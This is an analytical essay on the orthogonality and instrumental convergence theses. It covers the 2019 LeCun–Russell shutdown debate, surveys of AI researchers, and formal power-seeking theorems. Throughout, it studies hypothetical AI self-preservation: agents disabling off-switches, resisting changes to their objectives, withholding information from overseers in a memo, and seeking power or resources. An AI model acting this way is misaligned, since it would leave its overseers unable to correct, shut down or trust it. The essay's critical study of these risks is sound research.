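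Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, surveyed methods for making chatbots and similar systems behave as people want. They write that "any combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible", omitting all of Bostrom's hedges. On convergence, they first say cautiously that agents "may be incentivized" to share instrumental goals. But they then explain that such goals help with "any final goals", and call them likely for "any AI agents". They also count situational awareness among the consequences of convergence. That is a stretch, because knowing whether one is in training or in use is an ability, not a goal, though an agent might want to acquire it.

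| Work | Thesis | What it says | Compared with Bostrom's formal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in *Spectrum* | Orthogonality | Quotes Bostrom exactly, and calls the thesis "just a given" | Neutral in wording, stronger in confidence |
| Russell, in *Spectrum* | Convergence | Self-preservation and the rest are "subgoals of any objective" | Stronger |
| Sarma and Hay | Orthogonality | Any level with any goal, but "not a free orthogonality" | Stronger in the quotation, weaker in their own comment |
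| Sarma and Hay | Convergence | Quote Bostrom's summary, in which agents "will" pursue similar goals | Stronger, because "likely" is missing |
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | Orthogonality | "Essentially any level" with "any type of goal" | Slightly stronger |
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | Convergence | Instrumental goals "often coincide", but "almost any" system will seek self-improvement | Neutral at first, then stronger |
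| Shen and colleagues | Orthogonality | "Any combinations" are possible | Stronger |
| Shen and colleagues | Convergence | Agents "may be incentivized", yet the goals help "any final goals" | Weaker, then stronger |

The arguments in these works rely only on the point that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so Bostrom's own wording would have supported them just as well. The difference might mislead readers who first meet the theses there and take "any" literally.

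### The exchange of October 2019

On 26 September 2019, *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and in October a long argument followed in the comments. Somebody copied the argument to LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

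Zador and LeCun think that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The two went together in our evolution because clever primates could rise in the group and have more offspring. But intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more "than horns do". Female Asian elephants, for example, are clever but live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Machines did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

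That last remark is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun find it reassuring because intelligence with no goals of its own has no built-in wish to rule, while Bostrom found it alarming for almost the same reason. The article leaves out instrumental convergence, as a commenter called Elliot Olds pointed out under LeCun's post. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it would lose money.

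Russell then described his toy decision process, in which the agent has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct, but still switches off the human. He said nobody could answer this point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He complained that Russell had called him stupid in an interview with *Vanity Fair*, and said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". So he accepted that a machine with a fixed objective and no safeguards could have reason to resist its owners, but denied that anyone would build one. The two men disagreed about what developers will do, and arguments from orthogonality to catastrophe also need a premise about that.

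LeCun also replied that a robot loses interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. This is correct for a task with a clear end, if the robot is satisfied that it has finished, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to stop the robot halfway. He further argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, and asked why orangutans and other solitary animals don't try to dominate if that is wrong. But the example doesn't show that instrumental goals are weak. Convergence predicts that an agent will seek dominance where that would serve its goals, and a solitary ape has little to gain from subjects. The article itself says that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.

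Zador questioned whether killing the human is the best solution. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful would take a great risk by attacking people, because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off-switch. Russell answered that killing the human is optimal in the problem as he had specified it. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Zador then compared the robot's choice to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a solution but not a natural one.

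Russell and Zador were both partly right. The threat of retaliation gives the coffee robot a reason not to press the button, and if the threat is serious enough, the robot leaves people alone. Russell's model leaves out retaliation, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real machine would attack anyone. But Zador's force field undermines his own argument, because it also protects the off-switch, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Bostrom had warned that we can't predict the means a machine would use.

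#### Can people correct the objective?

LeCun's main argument was that people can change a machine's objective when it goes wrong. He compared leaving out safeguards to building cars without brakes. Laws and education already correct people and companies, he said, though he admitted that they sometimes fail. He thought machines should be much easier to correct because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that nobody should build a coffee machine that can kill and has no guidance about priorities, and she was optimistic that research would supply that guidance. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write down, and that businesses are under pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

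LeCun's example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook's system wasn't very intelligent, but its enormous audience made it extremely powerful, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures against them.

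The Facebook case supports Russell and LeCun on different points. It shows that competent people do give powerful systems bad objectives, which LeCun had said only the "unbelievably stupid" would do with a superintelligence. It also shows that they can notice and change course. It can't show whether they could change course if the system had a reason to stop them and the ability to act on it, because Facebook's algorithm did not model the possibility that anybody might replace its objective.

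An agent that maximises a fixed objective has reason to resist changes to that objective, just as it has reason to resist being switched off, since a rewritten robot won't fetch the coffee either. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. If it holds, the machine has reason to disable the means of correction that LeCun relied on, but Russell hardly used this gap in LeCun's case. LeCun came close to the point near the end, when he listed what he and Russell might agree on. He wrote that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing powerful systems with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives". The convergence thesis offers an explanation of how objectives could become un-modifiable.

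Russell also said that the argument about instrumental goals covered any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and that nearly all AI at the time was of this kind. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without regard to any objective. This is a fair reply, because if training leaves a system with habits and no objective, the coffee argument doesn't apply to it, even if the training itself maximised one. But LeCun was describing the systems of 2019, and he expected machines driven by objectives to come eventually.

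#### Guardian machines

LeCun also proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He wrote that, with similar computing resources, it "will win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that even a superintelligence is vulnerable to physical attack, just as humans are vulnerable to viruses, which have no intelligence. Russell called the idea of a second machine "frankly terrifying" and joked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve.

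Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, was acting as a kind of moderator. He took Russell's joke to mean that the guardians would have weapons and could have badly chosen objectives themselves. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority over machines only. He also suggested using powerful AI to set the objectives of other AI, much as one network judges another's output in a generative adversarial network. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a judge that never changes doesn't work well.

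LeCun's rule that specialists always win is too strong. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions AlphaZero, a program that reached the state of the art in several board games with one general method, although it trained separately on each game. A guardian also has to recognise a misbehaving machine before fighting it, which is difficult if the machine has reason to behave well while anyone is watching. Guardians might still be useful. A limited guardian with a narrow task might be much easier to get right than a general machine, and Russell gave no reason to think otherwise.

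LeCun also claimed that an existential threat would arise only if people explicitly designed it. Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. People created corporations to maximise profit, and fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming decades ago and, in his words, "outwitted the rest of the human race". The comparison answers LeCun's general claim if climate change is an existential threat. It is weaker evidence about machines, because companies consist of people with their own ambitions.

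#### How the exchange ended

Bengio summed up the debate as a question of whether people can handle badly aligned objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. If failure meant the death of everyone alive, a 0.1% chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about how much to worry. Bengio also warned that a single careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system on purpose, a danger that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. He added that as systems gain power, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

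Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how often resisting people would be a machine's best plan. Russell gave one model in which it always is, and Zador guessed that the real cases come "close to a set of measure 0", meaning they almost never occur. Alexander Turner, who soon afterwards proved theorems on this question, complained in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objectives, then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine will learn to seek it.

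## How many AI researchers know the terms

LeCun and Russell both understood the argument for instrumental convergence, but most AI researchers may barely know the term. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, mostly academics, and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Yet about half agreed with a statement close to what the thesis predicts.

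Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 100 were PhD students, and roughly 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Field also sent it to safety researchers at the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Participants rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well.

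Four of the terms came from AI safety: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The other four came from machine learning. The table gives the share of people who chose one of the two lowest options for each term, starting with the least familiar.

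| Term | Area | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 63% | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 30% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 0% | 2% |
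| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit these figures. That 21% said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had at most heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true figure is higher if anyone chose "heard of it".

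The row for empirical risk minimization suggests that researchers can know an idea without knowing its name. The term refers to choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who have trained a model have done something like this, yet 43% of the respondents hardly knew the term. Similarly, a researcher could have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off without ever meeting Bostrom's term for it.

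Field did not ask about the orthogonality thesis, but one respondent wrote, in answer to an open question, that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no objectives of their own. The respondent used Bostrom's word for a different claim, that a system can be intelligent without having goals of its own.

### Knowing the name and accepting the claim

Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements. Fifty-one percent agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and 35% agreed that we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly.

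Only 37% of the respondents knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have accepted the statement about drives while knowing no more than the name. The true share is probably much larger, because the correlation between knowing the term and agreeing with the statement was only 0.17. In a sample of 111, two unrelated sets of answers would produce a correlation stronger than 0.19, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

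So more respondents accepted a claim like Bostrom's than knew his term for it, more than a decade after he introduced the term. They could have got the idea from films, from Russell's textbook or from thinking about it themselves, rather than from Bostrom's work, and one survey can't show how fast the idea or the term spread.

The statement also differs from the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" and said that many agents are *likely* to pursue certain goals because those goals are useful to them. Field's statement is that the drives *will* emerge, and it gives no reason. Someone might agree with it because AI systems learn from text written by people who want to survive, a reason unrelated to instrumental value. Someone else might accept Bostrom's thesis but disagree with the statement because of the word "spontaneously". Field's definition of instrumental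 convergence, in an appendix, is also stronger than Bostrom's, because it describes agents pursuing certain subgoals "regardless of their primary objectives", while Bostrom wrote of a wide range of final goals.

Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than academics and people in industry to expect a machine to want to survive, but far more doubtful that people could stop it. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, safety researchers gave the statement about drives an average of 3.71, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. On whether we can always turn AIs off, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively. In 2019 LeCun had disagreed with the safety researchers' view on that second question because he trusted competent people to build in safeguards.

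These averages are based on very few safety researchers, however. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. The shares Field gives for each profession (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others) fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, and 9.3% of 86 would be eight safety researchers.

### Whether familiarity leads to concern

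Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Knowing "instrumental convergence" correlated negatively with believing that we can always turn AIs off (−0.30) and that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field overstates the relationship by calling it strong. A correlation of −0.30 means familiarity with the term accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about turning AIs off. Field also reports that 29% of people familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. But if 21% of 111 people were familiar with it, that is about 23 people, and the 12-percentage-point gap is about three of them.

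Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their job and are also worried. If they were two standard deviations more familiar with "instrumental convergence" than everyone else, which is a guess, that difference and their much lower scores on turning AIs off would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within any profession.

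Field's survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed whichever text they read, and Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a clear explanation to reduce it. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

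The sample also limits the main result. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Field also recruited safety researchers through one fellowship, and they were almost certain to know the terms. Both would make the respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence than AI researchers in general, so the share of researchers who barely know it may be higher than 63%. The 70% for academics is perhaps a better guide to the wider field, though it is subject to the same bias in who replied. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

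### Gates's interviews in 2022

Field took the survey's statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Gates spoke to 97 researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. 92 of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, both large machine learning conferences, and five came through recommendations.

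Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI running a company that notices its plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down. It needs human approval, so it writes its managers a one-page memo that leaves out whatever might make them object. Gates then asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them in pursuing their goals, "and this is dangerous".

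Of the 91 researchers who answered, 55 (60%) said at some point that the argument was valid, and 51 said at some point that it was invalid, so about 15 said both during the conversation. Forty (44%) accepted the argument and never rejected it. The researchers were split roughly evenly. The transcript tagging was rather rough, because one person did most of it and nobody checked it systematically.

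The researchers who rejected the argument mostly said that people wouldn't design an objective that created such incentives, or that human overseers or other AI systems would catch the problem. LeCun had given both answers in 2019, and neither contradicts Bostrom's thesis. Gates's question combined the incentive with the danger, so a researcher who accepted the incentive but denied the danger would probably have called the argument invalid. These figures may therefore understate support for the thesis itself.

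The interviews give more direct evidence than Field's survey that people can accept an idea without knowing its name. Gates also presented interviewees with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 55 people who called this argument valid, 30 had not heard of "AI alignment", the usual name for the problem. But they had just heard the argument from Gates, so some may have been accepting it for the first time. The interviews show how persuasive the argument was to people who heard it explained, not how widely researchers already believed it.

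Much as in Field's survey, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were more likely to accept the argument about incentives, though again it is unclear whether one caused the other. Those who expected advanced AI to arrive eventually were also more likely to accept it. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is more encouraging than Field's result for anyone hoping to persuade researchers by explaining things to them, but a long conversation differs from a short text, and a lasting effect need not mean agreement. Gates also noted that very few of the people invited had replied, which biased the sample towards friendly ones. However, the invitation didn't mention AI safety, so the subject itself is unlikely to have drawn them.

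### Existential risk as a main worry

Far fewer researchers bring up such dangers unprompted. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London reported a survey of 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and 4.0% were about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

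The result depends partly on how finely one divides the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future systems. Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12.0%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That would be slightly more than malicious use alone, but malicious use and misuse together come to about 20%, and the great majority of researchers would still be most worried about something else.

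The question asked for only one worry, so the answers don't show how many researchers believe in a danger they rank lower. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to resist being switched off may still worry more about fraud or unemployment, because those are already happening. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also cites a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues object that questions of that kind treat researchers as if they could foresee the future and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The objection is reasonable, but asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show whether they believe the danger is real.

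O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Their data don't quite support this, since 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term. The answers do show that researchers rarely thought first of the scenario for which Bostrom used his two theses. The response rate was 7.6%, even lower than Field's, but the survey was much larger and did not recruit specially from a safety programme.

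The answers also date from June and July 2024. Tech Brew noted in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Opinion may have changed a good deal since. In a newer survey, reported by Tim Sandle in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

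## Turner's power-seeking theorems and his later criticism of them

Alexander Turner, who had found the 2019 exchange between Russell and LeCun confused, wrote his doctoral dissertation on where instrumental convergence comes from. He and several co-authors proved theorems showing that in certain simple environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Other researchers have cited the theorems as a formal version of the instrumental convergence thesis. The theorems are narrower than that thesis, and Turner now thinks they have little bearing on the AI systems people actually train.

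### How five goals became one

Bostrom listed five convergent values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. A theorem about all five would be hard to state, let alone prove, so researchers looked for a single quantity to represent them. *New paper* (2015), a short announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already explained Omohundro's drives as things that tend to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action".

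The model it announced comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They imagine a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. When it stops, it scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores. The agent always picks the strategy with the highest total.

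Suppose the agent cares only about region A, and people live in region B. It has 5 spare units of energy. Building solar panels in B takes 3 units, but the panels later return those 3 and produce 4 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", meaning a plan that needs some resources but eventually returns them all. The agent ends up with 9 units, and nothing that happens to B lowers its score. If it can do more in A with 9 units than with 5, it will build the panels. It will trade with others only while trading gains it more than taking their resources would.

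Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics isn't difficult and that the results will look trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model does counter the expectation that a powerful machine would leave us alone because it has no interest in us, since that indifference is what makes region B available. But it can't be used to establish how common cheap lunches are. If the people in B could defend it well enough, there might not be a cheap lunch there. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a different criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that the model really concerns how an agent trades off one region against another and adds little to familiar discussions of such trade-offs.

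The model leaves out self-preservation, goal-content integrity and cognitive enhancement, which are all on Bostrom's list. The agent stands outside all the regions, so nothing can destroy it, and its utility function never changes. It also finds the best strategy automatically, so it would gain nothing from thinking better. The model does include technology and the means of space travel, which it counts as "resources" along with energy and matter.

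### Turner's measure of power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced resources with a more abstract concept, power, which they defined as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They called their measure of it POWER. NeurIPS published a heavily revised version of the paper in 2021.

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used for his coffee robot. In these models, the next situation, or state, depends only on the present state, the agent's action and sometimes chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other.

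With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. A policy's visit distribution is the number of times it takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to it. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. Turner and colleagues treat the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there.

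The POWER of a state *s* is then

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V is the value of the best policy starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns the total into roughly an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

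In the paper's main example, an agent can go from its starting point to a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or through a one-way entrance into a left or a right room. Each room has two corners. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner and must leave the other at the next step. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

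- At shutdown, the agent gets the same reward for ever. Its average is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
- From a corner of the right room, the agent can settle in whichever corner pays more. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
- From the corner of the left room where staying is possible, the agent stays if that corner pays more and otherwise alternates. In every pair of steps it gets the larger reward first (2/3 on average) and then the reward of its original corner (1/2 on average). The second step counts γ times as much as the first, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

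So the right room gives the agent more power than the left, and both give it more than shutdown, as one would hope. But this ranking depends on how we choose the rewards. If we knew that the agent got a reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) has since given a closely parallel definition of power, but we can't infer from a definition alone what agents will tend to do.

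### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing convenient rewards by starting with any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives a simple example from the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose the game can end in only three ways: a ghost catches Pac-Man, he gets an apple, or he gets a cherry. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

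| Caught by the ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Getting caught is best in two of the six arrangements, and surviving is best in the other four. This is true for any three different numbers, so we can say that surviving is best in most arrangements without assuming which numbers are likely.

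The formal definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday one. Roughly, most reward functions favour one option over another if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. An even split therefore counts as "most", and ties count for neither side. The definition also applies when we start with a probability distribution over reward functions.

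The paper proves one theorem about keeping options open. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and one leads to a region that contains a copy of the region the other leads to. Here, a copy means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller region into an option in the larger. If the agent can enter these regions only by making this choice, then at every discount rate the action leading to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. That action also tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't come back after choosing the smaller region. In the example, the agent can do anything in the right room that it can do in the left, and can also stay in either corner.

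The proof starts with any reward function that makes going left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the matching states, which makes going right strictly better instead. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour going right as favour going left.

Exact copies of this kind are hard to find, so Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem about where agents end up. It concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards collected on the way don't affect that average, which depends only on the state or loop where the agent spends the rest of time. If one set of these final destinations contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining destinations, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

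Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent could stay for ever in some other state. In one *Pac-Man* position in the paper, going left leads to immediate death, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of other final situations reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual scoring.

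### What the theorems do not assert

Turner and colleagues call the claim that power-seeking is convergently instrumental "an instance of" the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits them with a "formal statement" of the thesis itself. That is too generous, because Bostrom's thesis is about "many" intelligent agents, while their theorems are about "most" rearrangements of rewards in particular environments. The change from "many" to "most" therefore doesn't make the claim stronger.

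Of Bostrom's five values, only self-preservation clearly appears in the theorems, in the form of avoiding shutdown. Goal-content integrity can't appear, because the reward function never changes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". One reader, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, pointed out that a previous version had claimed this as a theorem. The published model doesn't represent other agents separately, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

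Optimal agents also do not always seek POWER. In a small environment described in an appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniformly random rewards, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time. POWER is an average, so an option can have more of it by being occasionally much better, even if it is usually slightly worse.

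The same critical reader offered a simpler case, in which a car is on a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which is shutdown. The car can stay where it is or drive on, but never go back. If each place has an independent random reward and only the long run matters, the first place is the best of the five only a fifth of the time, so four times out of five the car drives on and permanently gives up an option. Turner replied, correctly, that the car still usually avoids the last place, since that is also the best only a fifth of the time. The theorem about final destinations concerns where an agent is likely to end up, but people can easily mistake it for a claim that the agent will hold on to its options at every step.

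Randomness also limits the theorems. If the ghosts in *Pac-Man* move at random, a player can still guarantee one particular ending by walking into a ghost, but may be unable to guarantee any other. The options after dying and after surviving then no longer match, and the proof fails. The theorems therefore don't show that survival is the better choice for most reward functions, though it may be. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet. They also warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, because agents often can't observe the whole situation in real tasks and learned policies are rarely optimal.

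### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their argument depends instead on whether its decisions are *retargetable*, meaning that changing the settings of its decision procedure can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. These settings might be a utility function or the rewards used in training.

Suppose that whenever some setting leads an agent to choose shutdown, we can rearrange it in *n* ways that lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose also that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead the agent to avoid shutdown as to choose it. In the two-room example, the agent can stay for ever in three places besides shutdown: one corner on the left and two on the right. We can swap the shutdown reward with the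 reward of any of these, so *n* is 3. Leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of the rearrangements, whereas the earlier paper guaranteed only half.

The theorem covers a very wide range of decision procedures. It applies to agents that choose by the expected utility of outcomes, even if they deliberately choose the worst one. It also applies to an agent that picks an ending at random, which survives two times out of three in the *Pac-Man* example, though it would be odd to say that such an agent seeks power. It does not apply to an agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

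Turner and Tadepalli applied their idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was long difficult for AI systems. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down the ladder. If an agent chooses its first move by the reward attached to the move itself, at least four-fifths of the rearrangements favour something other than climbing down. If every other move would kill the player, an agent rewarded for the move itself would therefore usually die, while an agent rewarded for later outcomes would usually climb down and live.

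Turner and Tadepalli also considered whether an agent would leave the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen and chose among them by its reward for the final one would usually leave. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never learns to leave, whatever rewards it is given within their scheme, because it explores too poorly to find what is outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and is probably much easier to retarget. They suspect that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and infer that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

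The first half of this seems plausible, since a method that can train a machine to clean a room, write software or play chess is more useful than one that can only do one of these. But a retargetable method also lets developers aim at the outcomes they want. Most addresses a taxi could drive to are outside the passenger's town, but that is a poor guide to how often passengers leave town. Turner and Tadepalli count the possible settings, but we would also need to know which ones developers are likely to choose and what the resulting systems would learn.

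Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training when counting goals. They point out that training rules out any goal that would have led to different behaviour, and they call the remaining goals the "training-compatible goal set". In the game *CoinRun*, for instance, an agent learned on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When tested with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

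Krakovna and Kramar, who worked at DeepMind, then imagine a trained agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. One available action shuts it down. Training did not constrain the rewards of the new states, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a compatible goal. Suppose shutdown is the agent's best choice. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so swapping it with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to makes avoiding shutdown better. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, again leaving ties aside, which is at least 90% for nine states.

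The agent must also care enough about the future. A state counts towards *n* only if it is worth more than one discounted visit. At γ = 0.9, a state the agent can reach in one step and then stay in forever is worth 10 visits, but if it takes 30 steps to reach, it is worth only about 0.5.

To get from this count to a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal and that training picks it at random from the compatible set. They list both among their simplifying assumptions. The second is hard to accept because it means that training teaches the agent nothing about what to value in new situations. Their own example suggests that training does teach this. The *CoinRun* agent generalised wrongly, but it kept running to the end of the level instead of acting as though the value of every unfamiliar position had been shuffled. To predict whether a trained system will resist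 shutdown, we need to know how systems like it generalise, which Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proof.

### Thorstad's three challenges

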